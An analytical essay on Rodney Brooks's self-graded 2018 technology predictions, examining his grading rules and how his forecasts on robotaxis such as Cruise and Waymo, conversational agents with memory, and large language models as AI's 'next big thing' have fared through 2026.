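# Rodney Brooks's Predictions Scorecard of 1 January 2023

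## The 2018 predictions and the rules for grading them

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and then its larger successor, from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, which makes home cleaning robots, and later started Rethink Robotics and Robust AI, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. On 1 January 2018 he posted three tables of dated predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. The fifth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), came out a month after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

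Brooks, who called himself a "techno-realist", wanted to temper people's expectations. In 2017 the press was full of claims that soon truck drivers would lose their jobs, roads would be safe and driverless, and work would begin on a human refuge on Mars. He thought most of it was hype. He also complained that nobody held forecasters, himself included, accountable. "Simply spouting off about this is rather easy to do," he wrote in the original post, because the speaker bears no responsibility for being right or wrong. He therefore put a year on each of his claims.

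Of the 43 rows in the tables, eighteen concern cars (including flying and electric ones), fourteen robotics and AI, and eleven spaceflight and a few other exotic kinds of transport. Some rows are about opinion, such as when the popular press will start running stories that the era of deep learning is over. (Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the dominant approach in AI at the time.) Others are about machines that remain a long way off, such as a robot that understands the existence of humans as well as a six-year-old does.

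Brooks chose the years by asking how far along each technology already was. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he took it to be "a long, long way off". If it existed only as a prototype, it was still a long way off. If versions of it were already in use at scale and the remaining work was mostly evolutionary, it might come fairly soon, unless people turned out not to want it. He knew this method could give dates that were too early, and offered IPv6, a new addressing scheme for the internet, as an example. It was ready in 1996 and badly needed. By his rules of thumb, everyone would have been using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

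### NET, BY and NIML

Each row has one or more of three labels. NET, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before the stated year. A NET 2023 prediction fails only if the event happens before 2023, so it is still correct if the event never happens. BY means that the event will have happened by the end of the stated year. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

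A few rows pair a NET with a BY to make a window. "NET 2023 BY 2027" means that Brooks predicts the event will happen from 2023 to 2027, and he grades each date separately as it falls due. A window is much riskier to publish than a NET alone, because the event can happen too early or too late.

Of the 43 rows, five have a window, four have only a BY date, six are NIML, and 28 rest on NET dates, though one of those 28 adds an unlabelled year for deployment. So on about four rows in five, Brooks can be clearly proved wrong only if something happens too soon. He seems to have preferred this. In the comments, a reader who worked on Metaculus, a website where people register forecasts as probabilities, asked whether a date meant a 50% chance. Brooks replied that most of his dates were NETs and that he was "100% sure" the events would not come earlier, which he said would make him easy to score.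 He told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

### The colours and the January 2023 tally

Brooks (2019) set out a colour code in the first review and has used it since. He added one grade, "hemming and hawing", in January 2025.

| Colour | When a date gets it | Number in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The BY event happened in time, or the NET year arrived without the event | 14, four of them new |
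| Red | Too pessimistic: the event came before the NET year, or before 2050 for a NIML | 1 |
| Deep blue | Too optimistic: the BY year passed without the event | 1, the first ever |
| Pale blue | Too optimistic: a NET date went green, but years later the event has still not come | 1 |

The red grade is for Brooks's prediction that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off. By January 2021 he had decided that many of them already had. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called it his one hot-headed prediction and said he had written it out of frustration. The deep blue grade is for Boeing, which had yet to fly a crew. Brooks had expected it to become the second company to launch people into orbit on an American rocket by 2022. The pale blue grade is for a prediction about special freeway lanes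 for driverless cars, which he had dated NET 2021. In January 2021 he called himself "technically correct" because no such lane had appeared before 2021, but he remarked that nobody seemed to be working on one, and a year later he changed the colour.

Green marks two different outcomes, an event that happened by its BY date or one that had not happened before its NET date. Four predictions in the 2018 tables were dated NET 2023: driverless package delivery in a major US city, a garage where cars drive off and park themselves, the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning, and a laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context. In Brooks's judgment, none of the four had happened by the end of 2022, and he reported four new greens. He did not name the new greens, so matching them to these predictions is an inference, but the count supports it. Applying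 his rules to the tables row by row gives ten greens by January 2022 and fourteen with these four added.

Nine of the fourteen green rows are NET dates that arrived without the predicted event having happened. The other five required something to happen. Two of those were launches, which anyone can check. The other three were about academics and journalists noticing the limits of deep learning, and Brooks decided what counted as noticing. One of these, "academic rumblings", is hard to call a prediction, because he dated it BY 2017 in a post published on 1 January 2018 and commented beside it, "Oh, this is already happening".

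### How much a green is worth

Forecasters who want to compare track records usually state probabilities and then compute a Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

Suppose two people are asked at the start of 2018 whether driverless vans will be delivering packages in some US city by the end of 2022. One says 10% and the other says 40%. If the vans don't arrive in time, the first person's Brier score is 0.10² = 0.01 and the second's is 0.40² = 0.16, which is sixteen times worse. Under Brooks's system, both can write NET 2023, because each thinks the vans will probably not arrive in time, and both get a green. The colours therefore don't distinguish a confident forecast from one close to even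 odds. If the vans do arrive in time, both people get the same red, though their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36.

If we take Brooks at his word, each NET date implies a probability of zero that the event comes early. Twelve NET dates had fallen due by January 2023. Eleven held, counting the one about the freeway lane, which was right to the letter, and the one about venture capitalists did not. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, a forecaster who is certain scores 0 on each hit and 1 on each miss, so Brooks averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Someone who copied his list but gave each event a 10% chance of coming early would have averaged (11 × 0.01 + 0.81)/12, or about 0.077, which is slightly better. Twelve predictions are far too few to make anything of the difference, but the calculation does show how much a single miss worsens the score of a forecaster who is "100% sure".

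### Marking his own work

Brooks grades his own predictions. In January 2025, readers of the technology forum Hacker News discussed that year's review in a thread called *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One reader, qznc, said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put the predictions on a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket. Another, sashank_1509, found the review self-congratulatory about driverless cars and thought the standard so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing a company did would meet it.

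The charge of ambiguity is fair for some predictions but not others. "Flying cars reach 0.01% of US total cars" is fairly precise, but "Dexterous robot hands generally available" is open to interpretation. When a reader asked in 2018 how to test the latter, Brooks joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it. Shortly before posting the predictions, he had tweeted that astronauts first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's tracking did use machine learning, because it used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for cleaning up noisy measurements. Brooks thought the argument absurd. He concluded that people would stretch definitions to claim that his predictions had already failed, so he would have to be as exact as he could, though he admitted that real precision was "almost impossible".

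But an author can stretch definitions too, and without an outside referee nobody can overrule him. In January 2022, when Brooks judged that the press was about to stop treating the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) as a measure of progress, he added a note asking whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. He can also change the procedure. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retired the long tables and graded seven dates before they fell due, three of them as far off as 2028. His reasons for most of the early grades are good, but a referee might still have asked him to wait.

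A forecaster can also collect greens by choosing easy dates, which for a NET are the near ones. "Not before 2023" is a weaker claim than "not before 2036", and it is hardly a claim at all if nobody is building the thing in question. Pale blue is meant to catch this, but Brooks applies it only when he chooses. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, said that two of the developments he had made predictions about, the freeway lanes and the self-parking garages, had stalled because no one was working on them, and asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" He marked the lanes pale blue that same day. A year later the garage prediction came due, and he graded it correct although still nobody was working on them.

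One of several points in Brooks's defence is that anyone can regrade his predictions, because he has never rewritten the 2018 post, even to fix typos. The later tables do contain an error, however. The original post and the reviews of 2019, 2020 and 2021 date the first driverless taxi service in a major city NET 2022, but from January 2022 onwards the table has NET 2021. Brooks (2025) nevertheless stated that the text of the first three columns had not changed since 2018, and he repeated this a year later. The change did not help him, since 2022 was the bolder date and he marked the prediction green in January 2022, when either year would have earned that grade. It looks like a copying mistake, but a third-party platform would have prevented it.

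Brooks also admits that he was too optimistic. Brooks (2020) already worried that he had "bought into the hype too much", and by January 2023 he believed that things would go even more slowly than he had thought five years before. In January 2021 he wrote that he would not let anyone use Covid to void the missed forecasts for 2020, because unexpected trouble is what optimistic forecasters leave out. This is honest, but it hurts his case less than it seems to, because his whole argument is that technology takes longer than people think, and a date of his that turns out too early supports it. A red grade does weaken the argument, but there was only one.

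The best answer to the charge that Brooks chose easy dates is how readers saw them in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalled that many readers thought him very pessimistic, and that some took great offence when he said electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The comments under the original post are more mixed. One reader found "an element of scepticism – or pessimism". Another expected robots offering pet-like company within five years, whereas Brooks had put a robot as intelligent and faithful as a dog at NET 2048. Others called the dates realistic, "even a bit optimistic".

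The car industry's own forecasts are firmer evidence than anyone's memory. In 2017 Brooks copied down 23 predictions by industry leaders about when driverless cars would arrive. Seventeen gave a year no later than 2021, and none of those had come true when Brooks went through the list in January 2022.

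## Self-driving cars in 2022 and the grades they received

Brooks began the car section of his January 2023 review with the industry forecasts he had copied down in 2017. None was for 2022. The seventeen that had already missed their dates had still not come true, and Brooks (2023) expected the ones for 2024 and 2025 to fail too. By January 2026 he had marked all of those as missed.

Brooks wrote "I am no longer alone" in reference to his doubts about self-driving cars, and listed evidence. Bloomberg had complained that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI, their joint venture, after investing $3.6 billion in it. Toyota and Mercedes now expected to keep a human driver involved. Amazon had ended a project to deliver packages by robot.

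The Argo item holds up. In *Hailing a taxi with no one behind the wheel*, Muller (2022) reported for the news site Axios that enthusiasm for the sector was flagging after Argo's "sudden demise". But Muller had also just ridden in a driverless taxi in San Francisco and had thought, for the first time, "This might really happen!" Opinion at the end of 2022 was more mixed than Brooks's list suggests. The Amazon item is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote of driverless vehicles taking packages to people's houses, but Amazon's machine, Scout, was a robot the size of a picnic cooler that travelled on the sidewalk, so its end is poor evidence about delivery vans.

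Brooks was hardest on Tesla, which charged $15,000 for software named "Full Self Driving". He pointed to tests by Chuck Cook, an airline pilot and Tesla enthusiast in Jacksonville, Florida. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had sent engineers to tune the software for Cook's neighbourhood, but it was still unreliable there. Brooks argued that if the software fails sometimes, the driver has to pay attention all the time, so the buyer doesn't get full self-driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused Tesla of misleading advertising in an administrative case, which Brooks described as a court fight over the name. Musk had also promised a million robotaxis by 2020, and Brooks put the actual number at "solidly zero".

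Brooks's biggest omission was Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had been carrying passengers in Chandler, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat since 2019, and in 2022 it extended the driverless service to downtown Phoenix. In January 2020 Brooks had called the Chandler service "a big step forward", but said it was not yet a driverless taxi service. Three years later he mentioned Waymo only as one of the companies whose cars he saw collecting data near his home. He called the service run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, "much more impressive and real than any other company's attempts at deployment". That judgment seems hard to defend given Waymo's service in Phoenix.

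### Three rides in San Francisco

Brooks had tried Cruise himself late on 26 May 2022, when he and a colleague, Mohamed Amer, took three rides in 90 minutes. He described them in detail in *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (2022). The rides were free at that stage. Cruise ran them only from 10:30pm to 5am in good weather, and excluded crowded districts such as Chinatown.

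The first destination was 2.5 miles away by the most direct route, but the car drove 4.8 miles, going eleven blocks west and then ten blocks back east, mostly on empty streets. In the one stretch of traffic it braked hard whenever a vehicle passed on the right, which reminded Brooks of teaching his four children to drive. The cars also avoided unprotected left turns, where a driver has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and made three right turns instead.

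The third pick-up was hazardous. Brooks and Amer stood by an empty parking space and waved, but the car stopped about thirty feet away, on the far side of some construction work. They had to walk along a live traffic lane to reach it. Brooks wrote that even the most taciturn taxi driver would not have made that mistake.

In the January review he said that Cruise was slower "by a factor of two" than any human-driven service. He based this on a single Uber estimate, which he looked up one evening that week for the route of his first ride. It was half as long as his Cruise trip had taken, even at a busy hour. He blamed both slow driving and Cruise's avoiding traffic, but the detour alone made the trip 1.9 times as long as the direct route, so it could account for nearly all of the difference.

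In May, Brooks had been fairly positive about the service. He thought it was already good enough for somewhere like a large retirement community, where it could run all day. Other people had more trouble. Amer's car had got stuck at an intersection three days earlier, and Cruise had to send people to retrieve it. A reporter for Fortune (2023) later had to walk the last several blocks at night after a Cruise car called Peaches stopped in the middle of the street.

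By January 2023 Cruise was charging for rides. Brooks congratulated the company, but he put its fleet at about 32 vehicles and its losses at $5 million a day, and concluded that it was "decades away from profitability". The loss figure is plausible, since he later reported that General Motors gave Cruise $1.9 billion in 2023, or about $5.2 million a day. But most of that money was for developing the technology, so we can't infer much from it about what each ride will cost once the fleet is large.

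### The grades of January 2023

The first taxi prediction was for a driverless service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and restrictions on weather and time of day. Brooks had marked it correct a year earlier, when he wrote that such a service had not appeared "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler", and that his date now looked wildly optimistic. Cruise then started a very similar service, except for the fixed stops, which he recorded as "movement". Cruise's service could not hurt his grade, because a NET ("no earlier than") date only rules out an early arrival. If the service counts, the date in his original post, 2022, was right to the year. Waymo's service in Chandler is a more awkward case because it began before either of the dates he has used, but Chandler is a suburb, and the prediction was for a "major US city".

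Brooks also predicted that driverless vehicles used only to deliver packages would operate in "very restricted geographies" of a big American city no earlier than 2023 (NET 2023). He wrote that this hadn't happened in 2022 and looked unlikely to happen soon. A reader objected to his January 2022 note that no vehicles were delivering packages anywhere. Starship, the reader wrote, had small delivery robots on the streets of Tallinn, Helsinki, Hamburg and several British cities, and many of the American campuses where they worked were in the middle of cities. Brooks replied that everyone he had talked to who had access to these systems said they were "largely teleoperated", meaning that people drove them remotely, but he gave no names or numbers. The European robots could not have changed a grade about American cities, but they did contradict the word "anywhere". Starship's robots are also the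 same kind of machine as Amazon's Scout, so if Scout's cancellation supports the prediction, similar robots that are still running should count somewhat against it.

The profitable self-parking garage (NET 2023) had not appeared either, though Brooks thought Tesla's software was probably already good enough for such a "small change application".

He added a prediction without a date: "There will be human drivers on our roads for decades to come." Only a ban on human driving, or something close to one, would prove this wrong.

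### Cruise's remote staff

In 2023, Cruise and Waymo both opened paid, 24-hour services in San Francisco. Brooks took about three dozen more Cruise rides that year, according to *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (2023). On the last ride, on 19 October, the car froze in an intersection as another car came straight at it, and he feared for his life until the other driver braked.

In early October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran the pedestrian over, then dragged the person about twenty feet while trying to pull off the road. California suspended the company's driverless operations before the end of the month, and Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II*, noted reports that Cruise had misrepresented safety information to regulators. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General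 Motors shut the business down in December 2024, after spending $10 billion on it over nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), wrote that sceptics had felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, though Waymo continued to operate.

Brooks was most upset by a New York Times report in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that they stepped in to help every 2.5 to five miles. Remote assistance of this kind is help or instructions that a person elsewhere gives to a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Vogt answered that the cars were getting such help 2% to 4% of the time. He said they opened a request every 2.5 to five miles, but many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked. The staff count also included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks (2024)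 was not persuaded. He wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" beside the first taxi prediction and added that one had to assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him into thinking nobody was monitoring the cars.

Brooks had some reason to feel misled, but *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car* (New York Times, 2022) had reported more than a year earlier that Cruise monitored its cars from a remote operations centre. Vogt told reporters that the cars might get "confused" and that the company might have to send technicians to retrieve them, though he called this extremely rare. Brooks also knew from Amer that Cruise could speak to passengers and send out a rescue crew. He would not have learned from either source that staff routinely guided the cars.

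### "Hemming and hawing"

A second, more ambitious taxi prediction was for a driverless service in a major city "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area". Brooks had dated it no earlier than 2032, but in January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early.

Brooks gave the prediction a new grade, "hemming and hawing", instead of a red. The grade is for something that seems to have arrived early when the underlying achievement is not what companies had promised. He was thinking of people in the loop, whom he said companies "never disclose". Later in the same post, he said the companies don't advertise remote help much "but they do acknowledge it".

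His other reason for not grading the prediction red, which is closer to the prediction's wording, was that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped. It sometimes dropped him half a block from his house in the rain, and he had no way to change the spot. The problem continued in 2026. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a ride that ended in the wrong place even though Brooks had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Still, Waymo can take a passenger close to most places in its area, and the prediction allowed for a restricted area.

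In that review, Brooks also said he thought that if Waymo could not expand fast enough within two years, with profit in sight, large-scale use of what he called "watered down autonomy" would be dead for at least a decade or two. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in regulators' data that it gave 4.08 million from July to September 2026 in California alone. In September it averaged about 357,000 rides a week there. Its progress toward profit is less clear, and nearly half of its California miles that quarter were driven without a passenger.

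### Fifty cities

In July 2026, 18 months early, Brooks marked as correct his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In 2018 he had meant "really driverless" taxis, but he now agreed to count services in which a remote person can intervene, "since the world has changed out from under me". He still excluded cars with a safety driver in a front seat, such as Tesla's. Even with this broader definition, he was sure that 50 cities would not have the service by the end of 2027.

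Brooks reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in a year. Waymo has grown faster than that. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in early September, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) put the number at 15 by late October. To reach 50, Waymo would therefore need to slightly more than triple in 2027. That would still mean adding 35 cities in one year, so Brooks will probably be right, but he relied on figures that were out of date within two months.

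FutureSearch also reported, from recall filings in November, that Waymo had a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and estimated that it was giving 550,000 to 700,000 paid rides a week nationwide. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of service across five of its markets, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). But on 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways, and within a week the company had suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

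The fleet is now about 140 times the size of the Cruise fleet that Brooks described in January 2023. It is still less than 0.002% of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States, the total Brooks used in 2018, so his prediction about human drivers is not yet close to failing.

These are his self-driving grades up to July 2026:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane for driverless cars only | NET 2021 | Correct in January 2021, too optimistic a year later |
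| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | NET 2021 (2022 in the original post) | Correct, January 2022 |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major city | NET 2023 | Correct, January 2023 |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Correct, January 2023 |
| Driverless lane where cars communicate and travel close together | NET 2024 | Correct, January 2024 |
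| Taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive | NET 2025 | Date passed; in January 2025 he thought it unlikely before 2050 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027 BY 2031 | NET correct, called early in July 2026; BY still open |
| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early in July 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in one major city | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing, January 2025 |

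### Did Brooks move the definition?

In January 2019, long before he learned how Cruise worked, Brooks wrote beside his first taxi prediction that a driverless service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". This partly answers critics who say he changed the meaning of "driverless" once driverless taxis arrived, because it shows that he did not invent the condition to save a grade.

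But Brooks himself explained in January 2025 that remote staff do not control the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator. They give advice that overrides some of the software's choices, such as telling a car to go around a truck that isn't going to move. The 2019 condition clearly rules out a person driving by video link, but it is less clear whether it rules out a person who only advises the car. In January 2026 Brooks argued that cars that get remote help fall short of "level 4", the industry's term for a car that needs no human to take over within set limits of place and weather. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, disagrees. Its standard separates remote assistance from remote driving and does not count advice as driving.

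Only the grade for the NET 2032 prediction depends on whether remote assistance is allowed. Brooks allowed it in July 2026 for the 50-city prediction, where doing so did not hurt his prediction. If he also allowed it for NET 2032, his only remaining complaint would be about where Waymo stops, and red would be the fairer grade. He seems to regard the matter as settled, since he left the NET 2032 prediction out of his July count of car predictions still open.

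Brooks has a better argument for caring about remote help, which is that driverless taxis are meant to save the driver's wages and remote staff reduce that saving. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, therefore named the rate of human intervention as the key measure for the industry. In January 2025 he cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he said people believed it was every few miles. Hubbard's figures for California show a far lower rate. Waymo recorded 161,824 "remote assistance stops" there from July to September 2026, about one for every 200 miles. This can't be compared directly with Cruise's figure of one every 2.5 to five miles, because Cruise counted every request a car opened, and Waymo's count of stops may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving.

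In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader argued that Waymo deserved to be called self-driving because it drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another reader, strange_quark, replied that a disengagement means a car reverts fully to manual control, so remote help does not count. By that definition, a car could ask for advice every mile and still have an excellent disengagement record.

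Requests for help also bunch together, which the average rate doesn't show. Vogt said Cruise's cars needed help 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, one person could in principle look after 25 to 50 cars, provided their requests didn't overlap. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company paused the service.

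## The conversational agent and the "next big thing" in AI

Two of the four predictions that Brooks had dated "no earlier than" (NET) 2023 were about AI. One was for a conversational agent and the other for the "next big thing" in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If it had counted as the agent he had described or as the next big thing, it would have arrived a month too early and the prediction would have been graded red. Brooks decided that it was neither. A year later he announced that the next big thing had arrived during 2023 and was the large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

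### An agent that remembers

In the original post, Brooks asked for a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and "does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". He dated a laboratory demonstration NET 2023 and deployed systems "2025", with no label.

To meet the first condition, an agent must remember what its user said days earlier. The second condition is variety, which the voice assistants of 2018 lacked. One reader told Brooks that his family had quickly reached the limits of their new Google Home, for instance when they tried to send an email. Another pointed out that many conversational systems seemed fine in short chats but lost coherence in longer ones, where the speakers have to agree on goals and keep track of them.

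Neither condition mentions speech. It comes in only through Brooks's comment beside the prediction, where he said there would be "a fast track from lab demo to wide spread deployment" because Google Home and Amazon Echo already existed as platforms.

In January 2023 Brooks gave two reasons why ChatGPT fell short of his prediction. Nobody seemed to have connected it or similar models to a spoken language system, and the text versions had not shown "any understanding of interactional context over periods of time with individuals". The first reason is weak, because a text-only agent could satisfy the prediction as he wrote it. The second is enough on its own, because ChatGPT at that time began every new chat with no record of the earlier ones.

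BlenderBot 2.0, a research chatbot that Brooks didn't mention, is a harder case for his date. Facebook released it in July 2021. It wrote short notes about a conversation, stored them and looked them up in later sessions, so it demonstrated long-term context in the laboratory well before 2023. But the prediction also requires the agent to avoid repeated patterns, and it is much more doubtful that BlenderBot did, so the green grade probably stands.

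### From "one half" to "too optimistic"

"One half of this happened this year," Brooks wrote in January 2024. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he agreed that it did not fall into recognizable patterns. This was generous, since many readers had learned to spot its verbal habits, but ChatGPT was far more varied than the assistants of 2018. The other half, memory, was still missing, because ChatGPT had nothing it could update, he wrote, except the "token buffer" of what it had just said.

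An LLM stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which stay fixed once training ends. During a chat, the software feeds the model the conversation so far as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model adds one token at a time. This string, which Brooks calls the token buffer, has a limited length. In early 2024, the buffer for a new chat held nothing about the user.

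OpenAI began testing a remedy six weeks after his note. ChatGPT could now save short notes about a user, and the software put them into the buffer of later chats. The weights stayed as they were. During 2024 the company extended this to paying customers and then to free users, and in 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats as well as the saved notes. Its main rivals followed:

| Chatbot | Spoken conversation | Memory across chats |
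|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | September 2023 | February 2024 (saved notes, first tests); April 2025 (past chats) |
| Gemini (Google) | August 2024 | November 2024 (saved notes); February 2025 (past chats) |
| Claude (Anthropic) | May 2025 | September 2025 (business customers); October 2025 (individual subscribers) |

These are the dates of first release, often to paying customers only.

Brooks did not take any of this into account in the January 2025 scorecard. He added only one comment to the AI table that year, about home robots, and reprinted the note that ChatGPT had no updatable memory, more than ten months after OpenAI had started to give it one.

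In January 2026 Brooks closed the prediction with the words "I was too optimistic". He wrote that doing the job with LLMs would require adding "some form of episodic memory" (memory of particular events) "and probably continuous model updating". People were working on this, but he thought they were still some way from an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". In July 2026 he listed the prediction without a new comment and left it out of his count of those still open.

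This standard is much higher than the one he set in 2018. An agent can carry context from week to week without understanding emotions, and the original wording does not require the model itself to change as it goes along. Elsewhere in the 2026 scorecard, he describes the missing agent as one that knows what has changed in the world since yesterday and what is likely to change tomorrow. That sounds more like another prediction in his table, for an AI system with an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, which he dated NET 2030.

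As worded in 2018, the prediction met its 2025 date. By the end of 2025, three leading chatbots could recall earlier conversations and hold spoken ones, and Brooks had already conceded the point about repeated patterns. Their memory is patchy, because the software has to select what to put into the buffer and can leave out something important, but it still counts as long-term context.

The 2025 date has no label, which complicates the grade. In the two other rows that give separate dates for a demonstration and for products, every date is a NET. If 2025 was a NET too, ChatGPT's saved notes arrived a year early, and a lenient grader would mark the prediction red. If Brooks meant that deployment would come by about 2025, the same grader would mark it green. "Too optimistic" makes sense only on the second reading, combined with his stricter idea of what the agent has to do, so he marked himself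 down on a date that was arguably very good.

Brooks was wrong about the fast track, because the home speaker platforms he had thought were ready in 2018 were among the last to get conversational AI. Battelle (2026) found in January of that year that people had got into the habit of talking to chatbots on their phones, but that home speakers were an "obstinate exception". The last Google Home in Battelle's kitchen served as "a glorified clock radio", and he expected Amazon, Google and Apple to put conversational AI into their speakers during 2026.

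### Waiting for a successor to deep learning

Brooks's other prediction was the emergence of the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning," which he expected no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that someone was already working on it, that papers about it already existed, and that none of the claims to the title before 2023 would prove correct.

A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann objected that deep learning was not going away. Yann described its general idea as assembling adjustable blocks and tuning them with gradient-based methods, which reduce a system's errors in many small steps. He compared it to the idea of the thermal engine, which outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he hadn't meant that deep learning would disappear. He expected the hype bubble around it to burst and a new bubble to form "around something different", which would replace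 deep learning as the "new poster child" for the power of AI. He thought applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning.

In January 2021 Brooks wrote that there were no real candidates yet, but that current systems lacked "common sense" and "attention", and that the next big thing might come out of efforts to supply them. By attention he meant what he had seen his 18-month-old grandson do at a locked door, which was to ignore most of the wood and try one grasp after another on the lock. The same post contains a long rant against GPT-3, which he said could not be "part of any serious product". GPT-3 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, so he had dismissed an early version of what became the next big thing.

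A year later Brooks had three candidates for the next big thing: transformers (a network design for handling sequences such as sentences), foundation models (large trained models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). All three came out of deep learning, which bothered him. He wrote that if nothing else turned up, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction".

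### Neuro-symbolic AI

By January 2023 his favourite was "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach in which a program uses explicit rules to reason about symbols that stand for things in the world. If the program is told that a cup is on a tray and that someone has carried the tray to the kitchen, it can deduce that the cup is in the kitchen and show each step. But somebody has to supply the rules, and the program can't find the cup in a photograph. A neural network can find the cup, but its knowledge is spread across many weights and nobody can easily check its reasoning. A neuro-symbolic system might use a network to recognize the cup and the tray, then rules to work out where the cup is.

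Brooks thought that many people were converging on this approach because it addressed things missing in LLMs. His evidence was thin. The journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence had appeared in the third quarter of 2022, and the term had been added to Wikipedia's article on symbolic AI that August. He wrote only that the idea had "a whiff of possibility about it", and added that he expected it to bring progress in the short term but not to stand the test of time. This doubt is compatible with his prediction, which was about what people would agree on, whether or not they were right.

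He also suggested that one might classify ChatGPT and Dall-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as neuro-symbolic, because both have "a lot more mechanism in them" than a plain deep network. ChatGPT, for example, needs a loop that picks each token and feeds it back to the model. This stretches the term a long way, because the loop contains no rules for reasoning. If such a loop were enough, almost any useful program containing a neural network would count as neuro-symbolic.

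In 2026 LLMs clearly get more attention than anything labeled neuro-symbolic, but systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods are common. In January 2025 Brooks noted that academics were surrounding LLMs with external mechanisms, many of which looked like conventional AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is a clear example of the combination. A language model suggests extra points and lines for olympiad geometry problems, and a symbolic program makes the deductions. Chatbots now often write and run a short program instead of doing a calculation themselves, though most people would describe this as an LLM using a tool. Brooks expects more of this in the decade to 2036, when he predicts LLMs will be "surrounded by lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in".

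### Do LLMs count?

In January 2024 Brooks called LLMs the "indisputable" next big thing and said this had been clear by March 2023. His prediction also required that the paper behind it already exist, and he cited *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer. He said he had been right about both the time window and the paper, but admitted he had been "a little lucky" with the first and "even luckier" with the second.

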